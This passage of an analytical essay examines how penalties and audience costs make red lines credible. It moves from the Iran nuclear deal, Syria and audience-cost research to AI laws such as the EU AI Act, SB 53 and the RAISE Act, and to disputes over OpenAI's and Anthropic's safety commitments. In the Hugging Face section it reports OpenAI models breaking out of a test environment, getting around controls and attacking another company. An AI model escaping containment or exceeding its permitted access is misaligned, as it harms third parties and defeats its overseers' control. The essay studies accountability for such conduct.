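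The United States was the first country to abandon the deal. Donald Trump withdrew on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region. American sanctions relief depended on waivers that the president had to renew every few months, so he could end it without snapback by not renewing them. The restored sanctions also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. European companies left, and Iranian oil exports fell by well over half.

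Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year while European governments looked for ways to preserve some of the trade. It then broke them one by one. It exceeded the limits on the size and purity of its uranium stock in July 2019, and began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. In the inequality (pq − r)C > G, r is the risk that the enforcer punishes the addressee even if it complies. For American sanctions, r had risen to 1. Iran could still lose its remaining trade with Europe, but most of the trade had already gone.

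The United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the council's 15 members objected that the United States was no longer a participant, and the council took no action. The rule let the penalty take effect without a vote, but members could still dispute who was entitled to start the procedure.

On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism for restoring sanctions on Iran, seven weeks before their right to do so expired. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later. The sanctions returned on 28 September. The mechanism had worked as designed, but Russia and China declared the result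 invalid. Because China buys most of Iran's oil, much of the penalty still depended on a government that rejected it.

By then Iran had suffered much worse. Israel began bombing it on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet, and the United States joined on 22 June. After snapback, Iran dropped its 9 September arrangement with the IAEA for resuming inspections. The United States and Israel began a larger war on 28 February 2026, again while Washington and Tehran were negotiating.

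The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal took great care to make punishment certain, but little guaranteed that Iran would keep its sanctions relief. A single participant could restore UN sanctions over the objections of all the others, but no participant could stop the United States from restoring its own. Iran's only remedy was to stop complying, which is what the deal was meant to prevent. When the Biden administration tried to revive the agreement in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again. American negotiators replied that they could not bind a future president.

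Two measures could have narrowed that gap. A treaty ratified by the US Senate would have been harder to leave, though two-thirds of the Senate would never have voted for this agreement. A neutral bank could also have held money to be paid to Iran if the other side withdrew while inspectors found Iran compliant, which would have given withdrawal a financial cost. Anyone designing a penalty for AI companies faces the same questions of what the companies get for complying and who can take it away.

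### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets the most severe fines in AI law. Since February 2025, it has prohibited practices including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, building facial-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, and inferring employees' emotions at work. A company that breaks one of these prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the prohibitions.

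Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. All of them must document their models and summarise the training data, with some exemptions for open models. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission enforces these duties. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission could not use those powers until 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

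These consequences are delegated to the Commission, which decides whether to impose them. It is better placed to do so than the finance ministers were in 2003, since it doesn't build AI models and expects no leniency in return. But it also weighs political repercussions, as it did when it recommended a zero fine in 2016. Most of the companies concerned are American, and in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

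The dates can also change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing most of the Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, less than nine months before they were due to apply.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The developer, not the state, chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and breaking its own framework is an offence.

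The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the reasoning behind the law. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own practices, requires them to disclose their evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. Legislators learn more about the risks before they write stricter rules. The law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

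*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The amendments that lowered the maximum also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

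New York similarly scaled back its RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, because she thought the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

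The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks, but they must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, while the attorney general seeks the main penalties. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

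An attorney general is a more independent enforcer than a company judging itself. But if only one official can sue, the penalty can go unused when that official is busy or reluctant.

### The complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had placed in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for models at that level to have safeguards against deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

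OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model did not. OpenAI conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

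OpenAI wrote the framework, including any ambiguity in it. A developer whose promises become legal duties has a reason to word them loosely, and it benefits again if it can also decide what they mean when it releases a model. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception covers statements about compliance, not a failure to comply.

The second accusation, in September, was simpler. In May, OpenAI had published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that divides risk into four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company said it would assess each new model in every category and assign it a tier from one to three, each with its own safeguards. Its next three major releases were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Nolan and Forlini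 (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the published safety reports for any of them. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. But the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI's models had just demonstrated that risk by breaking out of a test environment.

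On the public facts, the second complaint looks stronger than the first. OpenAI could have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. But when a large developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 also requires it to publish a summary of the risk assessments done under its framework and their results. OpenAI could still argue that the Preparedness Framework is the one that counts, although its page introducing the newer document describes that document as "focused on specific regulatory obligations". Settling this would require the attorney general to sue and a court to rule.

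### The Hugging Face investigation

California said that the July breakout, in which OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face, fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Mission Local, although it seemed to be the kind of incident the law's reporting rules were for. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why California's position was at least arguable. The laws of California, New York and Illinois each define four kinds of reportable incident, three of which require actual harm, from bodily injury upwards.

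The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models had certainly got around controls, but it was unclear whether they had deceived anyone or only used every available means to finish their task. A developer may need a full investigation to find out whether all the conditions apply, but the report is supposed to come before the investigation.

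OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily. It later asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. State officials pursued the company by other means. Iowa's attorney general led a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers in early August, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena later that month. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

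The next day, OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organisations of misaligned activity by its models. Bonta said developers whose models carry out cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable", and that his office was determining whether that applied here (Duball, 2026, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He had not accused OpenAI of a specific violation at that point.

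Investigating was reasonable, since another company had suffered a real attack, but it created an assurance problem like Iran's on a smaller scale. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. They suggest letting developers report some events in anonymous, aggregated form. American aviation addresses the problem more directly by usually waiving the penalty for pilots who report an inadvertent violation to a confidential NASA-run system within ten days, though not after an accident or a crime.

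### What a violation costs

How much a maximum fine matters depends on the size of the company. The table shows how long two imaginary developers would each take to earn the amount of the fine, treating a euro as a dollar for simplicity.

| Maximum fine | Developer with $500 million in revenue | Developer with $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million | 18 hours | 26 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation: $3 million | 2 days | 79 minutes |
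| EU, general-purpose model duties: 3 percent | 11 days | 11 days |
| EU, prohibited practices: 7 percent | 26 days | 26 days |

Unlike the European fines, which increase with a company's size, the American fines are least burdensome for the largest developers, which are the most likely to build the most dangerous models.

Suppose a promised safeguard would delay the larger developer's next model by four weeks, and the model will raise revenue by 5 percent. Skipping the safeguard would then bring in about $77 million. A $1 million fine would be far too small to deter that, even if the developer were certain to pay it. The European maximum of $600 million would deter it if the developer saw more than a 13 percent chance of having to pay.

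A $1 million penalty may be enough to enforce a duty that takes little effort, such as publishing a risk tier. The total also depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53's penalty clause does not explain. If the Midas Project is right about the missing tiers, OpenAI could owe up to $3 million for one violation per release, or $12 million for one violation per category in each release.

Fines are only part of C, the total cost of being punished. A lawsuit would expose internal documents and alarm business customers. A victim could also sue for damages under ordinary law. These costs may well be larger than the fine, but they are harder to foresee, so they deter less reliably than a statutory fine of the same size.

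California legislators had earlier tried to tie penalties to the cost of training a model. Under SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, a developer whose violation caused serious harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of what it spent on computation to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computation cost $1 billion, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million.

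### Federal pre-emption

The reliability of state penalties depends on the states' authority to impose them. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December, Trump issued an executive order suggesting several grounds for challenging such laws. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, these include interference with interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulation and violation of the right to free speech.

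An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the federal government has to persuade a court or Congress to block it. It has also explored using its regulatory agencies. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed one such effort, after the Federal Communications Commission suggested that it might override state AI laws itself. The states have kept their laws so far, but a developer that thinks SB 53 may not survive has less reason to fear it.

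Companies and the White House object that fifty different sets of state rules would be costly to follow, and the different reporting deadlines in California and New York lend this some support. SB 53 partly addresses the problem by letting California designate a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as its own, so that developers who follow the federal standard also satisfy the state's reporting rule. A federal law with real penalties could impose stronger consequences than either state does. So far, however, the White House and developers have agreed only on a nonbinding framework of commitments on internal oversight and independent audits. If that agreement displaced the state laws, developers would no longer face even a $1 million penalty for breaking their own frameworks.

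### When automatic penalties misfire

The obvious argument against removing discretion is that the evidence may be wrong. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches. If the alarm had triggered an automatic launch, it might have started a nuclear war.

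The failures in Europe and Iran happened despite good evidence. The French and German deficits were not in doubt in 2003. In 2018 the evidence favoured Iran, and a president with full discretion punished it anyway. Giving a person discretion over penalties therefore prevents some mistaken penalties and causes others.

Automatic penalties can also make the evidence less reliable. In 2004, the EU discovered that Greece's deficit for the previous year was 4.6 percent of GDP, not the 1.7 percent Greece had first reported. The more certain a penalty is, the more a government gains by falsifying the figure that triggers it. An AI developer that runs its own safety tests has the same temptation, and it can avoid a penalty without lying by testing badly. OpenAI's proxy tests for long-range autonomy also leave much room for honest disagreement. A rule that fined a company whenever a model had that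 ability would have needed a measurement that did not exist.

These problems are much less serious if only an easily reversed first step is automatic, as with alarms at data centres. With the same inspectors, who catch 80 percent of violators and wrongly accuse 5 percent of compliant developers, an automatic fine of 100 costs a violator 80 on average and a compliant developer 5. The alternative is an automatic pause, which costs the accused developer 5, followed by the fine only if an independent second check with the same error rates confirms the violation. A violator then loses 68 on average and a compliant developer 0.5. This cuts the compliant developer's expected loss by 90 percent, while the difference between the two losses, which is what deters violations, falls only from 75 to 67.5.

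The pause must continue until the second check is finished, or a developer could wait for the pause to lapse. The check also needs a deadline, because a pause that would otherwise cost the developer little would ruin it if the regulator never finished. If the check clears the developer, the state could compensate it for the lost time. That would cost the state little as long as its inspectors were accurate, and it would give developers an assurance that Iran never had.

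## Audience costs: whether backing down is punished at home

Many red lines have no court, bond or treaty to enforce them, but whoever declared one may still keep it for fear of how people on their own side will react if they back down. Political scientists call that reaction an audience cost. It includes only the extra penalty for making a commitment and then abandoning it, so if voters would be just as angry with a president who had said nothing and done nothing, the audience cost is zero.

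An audience cost works like a bond that the declarer forfeits if he backs down, so it raises q, the chance that he carries out the consequence. With a self-binding line, it is often the only penalty.

### Fearon's argument

Each side in a crisis knows how willing it is to fight, and each gains by exaggerating, so words alone should convince nobody. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, explained how public threats might convince people anyway. His argument has four premises:

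1. Crises happen in public, so citizens can see whether their leader makes a threat and whether he carries it out.
2. Citizens punish a leader who escalates and then concedes more than one who concedes at the start.
3. The penalty grows as the confrontation goes on.
4. The rival government knows all this.

In Fearon's model, each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. Suppose that a leader would lose 15 by fighting and 5 by backing down at once, and that each week of public confrontation adds 2 to the loss from backing down. After five weeks the two losses are equal, and from then on he would rather fight. A bluffing leader will want to back down long before that, so one who keeps escalating shows that he is probably serious. His rival then backs down, unless the rival would also rather fight by then, in which case they fight.

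In Fearon's model, military strength has no direct effect on who backs down once a crisis has started, because both sides can see it beforehand and have already allowed for it. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and Fearon expected that side to be the democracy.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a threat believable. He *ties his hands* when he does something that will hurt him only if he fails to follow through, such as making the threat in public. He *sinks costs* when he spends resources up front, whatever happens later, as when he mobilises troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, despite a greater risk of war, because they lose nothing if the threat works. Real measures often do both. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) points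 out that mobilising troops costs money but also makes victory more likely, and that leaders may find it worthwhile to bluff once a model includes both effects.

### What the experiments measured

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, gave more than 1,000 American adults an account of an invented crisis in which one country invaded another. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In the other, he threatened to push the invaders back, then did nothing when they carried on. The invasion succeeded in both versions. About half of those who read about the empty threat disapproved of the president's conduct, compared with a third of those who read that he had stayed out, a difference of 16 percentage points. The penalty was larger when the president had escalated further, and larger among politically active people.

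That gap shows that an audience cost can exist, but not that it is large enough to change a decision. A president choosing between retreat and war compares how unpopular each would be. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, noted that Tomz had not compared the political damage from backing down with the damage from going to war. They ran two large survey experiments that measured approval after every outcome, including war.

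Tomz's comparison also combines two differences, because the second president both threatened force and broke his word, while the first did neither. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the two by adding a president who makes the threat and carries it out. Suppose that 60 percent of people approve of the president who stays out, 50 percent of the one who threatens and fights, and 35 percent of the one who threatens and backs down. The usual experiment would report an audience cost of 25 points. Only 15 of those points would be a penalty for inconsistency, and the other 10 would be a belligerence cost, the penalty for threatening force at all.

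Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the usual experiments may overestimate how much people care about a leader's inconsistency. Hawks mostly object to the broken word, while doves also object to the threat itself. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) adds incompetence as a third reason for disapproval, since respondents may simply think that a president who makes a threat and then backs down is bad at his job.

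Most of this research concerns threats, whereas an AI developer that promises to pause is promising restraint. The nearest equivalent to breaking that promise is a president joining a war after promising to stay out. Levy and colleagues tested both kinds of reversal in 2015 and found that the president lost support either way, though more for backing out of a threat. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021. People again punished a president for abandoning a threat, but they supported one who broke a promise to stay out as much as one who had been consistent. Nobody has shown that people judge companies the same way, but if they do, a promise of restraint is less reliable than a threat.

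A good excuse also reduces the audience cost. In experiments like Tomz's, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that the cost shrank dramatically when the president cited new information that made backing down the sensible choice. The Reagan administration had such an excuse in the 1980s, when it dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there.

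### What the historical record adds

If audience costs matter as much as Fearon thought, historians should find leaders who worried about them and rivals who counted on them. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for both in crises since 1945, found hardly any, and gave four reasons why.

Leaders rarely make threats that bind them to act. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises found no threat that created a commitment the government did not already have. Governments preferred to warn of "grave consequences" and decide later how to respond.

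Citizens also care more about the policy than about consistency. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public opposed a fight and then punished its leader for not starting one. After French troops reached Fashoda on the upper Nile in 1898, the British public was furious with France, and the cabinet pressed the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, to stand firm. That pressure led him to publish hard-line diplomatic correspondence. Publishing it seemed to commit him to that position, but the audience cost added little to the pressure he was already under.

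Their third reason is that people who care about national honour dislike a retreat whether or not anyone made a threat. The last is that audience costs work only if a rival dictator studies the other country's public opinion, guesses how voters would react to a retreat and believes that the country's leader fears that reaction. Psychologists find that people tend instead to treat an opponent as a single actor who does what he wants. In 2012 the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and likewise found no evidence that audience costs had mattered.

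Defenders of the theory reply that strong audience costs would leave few examples of leaders being punished, because leaders who expect punishment for an empty threat avoid making one. Snyder and Borghard accept part of this, but they point out that a threat can only commit a leader if backing down carries some risk of punishment, and that leaders do sometimes back down publicly. Britain backed down in the Suez crisis of 1956, which they consider the clearest ultimatum among the crises they studied, and they found no punishment for the inconsistency.

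The surveys and the histories provide evidence on different questions. Unlike a historian, an experimenter can change one detail and hold everything else constant, so Tomz's result is good evidence that many people dislike an empty threat when someone points it out to them. But respondents give up nothing by disapproving, hear no competing news or rebuttal, and are not choosing between candidates. A survey of citizens also cannot show what a foreign leader believes. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, stresses that citizens must also learn enough to judge the policy, and they learn it from politicians with a stake in that judgment and from media that may be wrong or biased.

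### Audiences in autocracies

Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that party officials and generals can remove leaders in many autocracies, as voters can in democracies, and that this threat creates audience costs if those elites can coordinate and foreigners can see the danger to the leader. Her statistical analysis of international disputes indicated that democracies were no better than most autocracies at generating these costs. The main exceptions were regimes like Saddam Hussein's Iraq, where the leader controlled the careers and lives of anyone who might act against him.

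Jessica Chen Weiss showed that an autocracy can also use protests to make backing down visibly riskier, because nationalist crowds can turn against a government that gives in. Beijing did this in 1999, when it allowed angry protests outside American diplomatic buildings after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, it kept students off the streets, which left it room to compromise.

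Democracies may still have an advantage in information. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press, because without one the public cannot reliably tell whether a leader's foreign policy has failed.

### Syria

On 20 August 2012, during Syria's civil war, a reporter asked Barack Obama about the chemical weapons held by Bashar al-Assad's government. Obama said his red line was seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He warned of enormous consequences but did not specify any.

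The phrase "a whole bunch" left room for small attacks. In June 2013, the White House said that Assad's forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, several times on a small scale and had killed 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising military aid to the rebels. Then, on 21 August, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus. The American government put the death toll at 1,429, while British intelligence said at least 350.

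Obama prepared to strike. On 29 August, the House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against a motion that would have prepared the way for British participation, and the prime minister, David Cameron, accepted the result. Two days later Obama announced that he had decided to attack but would ask Congress first. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 10 to 7 in favour. Neither chamber held a full vote, because on 10 September Obama asked Congress to wait.

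By then, Obama had an alternative to a strike. On 9 September, his secretary of state, John Kerry, had said in London that Assad could avoid one by handing over all his chemical weapons, and Russia took up the idea within hours. The United States and Russia agreed on terms five days later, and Syria joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons. By late June 2014, ships had removed the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes Syria had declared.

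Syria had not declared everything. Its forces also used chlorine, which the treaty allows for industry but forbids as a weapon, and international investigators attributed several such attacks in 2014 and 2015 to them. On 4 April 2017, a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Donald Trump ordered a strike with 59 cruise missiles on the air base that the attacking aircraft had used. A year later, a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus, and the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites linked to chemical weapons. Syria and Russia denied that Syrian forces had carried out either attack.

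Audience costs should have been large, since Obama had made his threat on camera and the phrase was well known. But in a Pew poll at the start of September 2013, 48 percent of Americans opposed air strikes and only 29 percent supported them. After he postponed the vote, 67 percent approved of the decision to wait and try diplomacy. His overall approval rating stayed in the mid-forties that month. These results fit Snyder and Borghard's second objection well, since the public judged the policy and mostly forgave the inconsistency. Obama also tried to share responsibility for the commitment, saying in Stockholm that the world had set the red line, not him.

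Critics of the decision, including Obama's former defence secretary Leon Panetta, think it damaged American credibility. In their view, Assad learned that he could kill hundreds of people with sarin and lose only part of his chemical stockpile. Obama disagreed and later said he was proud of the decision. Air strikes could not have safely destroyed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an agreement removed them without the use of force.

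Both sides are partly right, because they are judging different demands. The red line failed to deter the chemical attack at Ghouta and others after it. The demand that Syria give up its stockpile mostly succeeded, which is rare for compellence. Assad had a clear assurance that a handover would cancel the strike, and the threat remained plausible as long as Congress had not voted it down. Carrying out the threat did not obviously work better. The United States struck within three days of a chemical attack in 2017, but the Douma attack followed a year later. No attack on that scale followed the larger strikes of 2018, but by then Assad had won back most of the territory he was fighting for.

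### Whether others remember

Panetta's criticism also depends on the claim that backing down in one place weakens a country's threats elsewhere. Russian troops seized Crimea six months after Ghouta, and many people saw a connection. Schelling had defended the general claim in the 1960s, arguing that a country's reputation for action is one of the few things worth fighting over.

The political scientist Daryl Press tested whether past behaviour determines credibility in his 2005 book *Calculating Credibility* by reading what governments said in private about their opponents. Between 1958 and 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly gave the Western powers deadlines to leave Berlin, then let the deadlines pass. If past behaviour determined credibility, American officials should have taken each new deadline less seriously, but Press found that they did not. They judged the threats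 by Soviet military power and by what Berlin was worth to Moscow. Press found much the same in his other cases.

In a 2015 statistical study, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found instead that countries that had backed down in a dispute were more likely to face another challenge. They argued that scholars like Press look for the effects of reputation too late, during crises, when the opponent has already considered reputation in deciding whether to start one. Fearon described the same selection problem for deterrence. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data can't rule out that weak countries both back down more and attract more challenges.

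Crimea doesn't settle the matter, because Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, when few doubted George W. Bush's readiness to use force, and because Ukraine mattered far more to Moscow than to Washington. Most likely, backing down does some damage, mainly to the credibility of similar threats the same leader makes later, but the interests at stake at the time matter more.

### Who a developer's audience is

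Like the autocracies that Weeks studied, an AI company has a leader whom the public cannot vote out. In those autocracies, a leader's promises are believable only if a small group of insiders can remove or punish him and outsiders can see that they can. A developer that spends a billion dollars on safety research sinks a cost, which shows that it cares about safety, but the money is gone whether or not it later keeps a promise to pause. A developer that recruits researchers by promising to pause ties its hands, provided that they will leave if it breaks the promise.

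Staff have the most direct power, because a developer cannot easily replace its best researchers. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's contract to work on software that analysed military drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the pledge in 2025, and no comparable staff protest followed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the companies that once banned military applications and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

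Employees may also use their power for purposes other than punishing a company that backs down from a red line. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. The board existed partly to put the company's mission ahead of its profits, and many of the employees had shares whose value depended on the company's commercial success.

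Staff who leave can warn others only if they are free to talk. OpenAI used to threaten departing employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic also put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and retreated only after the public criticism of OpenAI. Such clauses keep information from a company's audience, much as censorship keeps it from a country's public.

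Customers can leave more quietly, but they usually react to things that affect their own work. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this to a period when its models compared less well with competitors' and to customers' objections to how long it keeps data from one model. He does not mention the company's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause.

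Customers and staff also need a better alternative if they are to punish a developer by leaving. A voter who is angry with a president can support the other party, but *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) describes developers retreating from their pledges together. *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reports that Anthropic still ranked first of nine companies in that month's index, with a C+. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic over its broken promise and joined a competitor would, by that measure, be moving to a less safe company.

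Regulators can penalize a developer for breaking a promise only where the promise has become a legal duty. They can still cite a broken voluntary promise as an argument for a binding rule. Such a rule may be the larger threat to a developer, although it would also bind the companies that kept their promises.

### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the most public attempt so far to punish a developer for backing down. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using a reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

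Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that CAIS's charges included the dropped commitment to pause. Frank (2026) reports in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed by the next evening. The signatories include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and several of the people behind campaigns for a pause.

Kertzer and Brutger's distinction helps interpret the list of signatories. Campaigners for a pause object to the race itself and would do so even if Anthropic had never promised anything, so their signatures are not evidence of an audience cost in the strict sense. But Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. He is unlikely to be angry that Anthropic won't pause, so his complaint must concern the gap between Anthropic's words and actions, or the power and regulation that signatories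 say it is seeking. Some signatories, such as Verdon and the Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, also run their own AI businesses.

The signatories can embarrass Anthropic, but few of them can do more. They did not announce a boycott or demand that it restore the commitment by a certain date. The statement would harm Anthropic only if it changed the minds of people with more direct power over the company, such as the researchers it wants to hire.

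Some safety researchers have already turned against Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who says that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September over safety and joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day the company's shares began trading. Anthropic has over 5,000 employees, so it can absorb a few such departures. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company remains true to its vision of putting safety at the centre.

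### What Anthropic's shareholders can do

Chief executives normally fear investors more than any other audience. Anthropic's founders designed its shares to weaken that pressure, as The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported before the company filed its registration statement. That filing, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of 26 October, sets out five classes of stock.

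| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1 percent | No |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
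| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Anthropic's founders would win a vote by 50.1 percent to 49.9 even if every other shareholder voted to punish them for breaking a promise. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning in its filing that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". The founders keep this control until the number of them in their holding company has been below three for 90 days. If most of them cannot agree on how to use the controlling share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders.

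Under this structure, shareholders cannot vote to punish Anthropic for abandoning a limit or to make it abandon one. Investors who want faster growth probably outnumber those who want a pause, so a founder who wanted to stop would have more freedom to do so than the head of an ordinary listed company. The promise is therefore less enforceable and depends more on the founders' own convictions.

The Trust is the only outside body that could discipline the founders. Its trustees have no financial stake, and they can elect and remove most of the directors. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. Employees also have little power to punish the founders through their vote, since it matters mainly when they side with the founders.

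Anthropic's investors can still sell their shares. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November, so a 10 percent fall would cost each about $2 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, so much of the loss would fall on the causes they support. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance profit against the public good, and Delaware law lets investors with at least $2 million of a listed company's shares sue over that duty. Judges generally defer to directors who were well informed and had no conflict of interest.

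### Whether anyone has measured the cost

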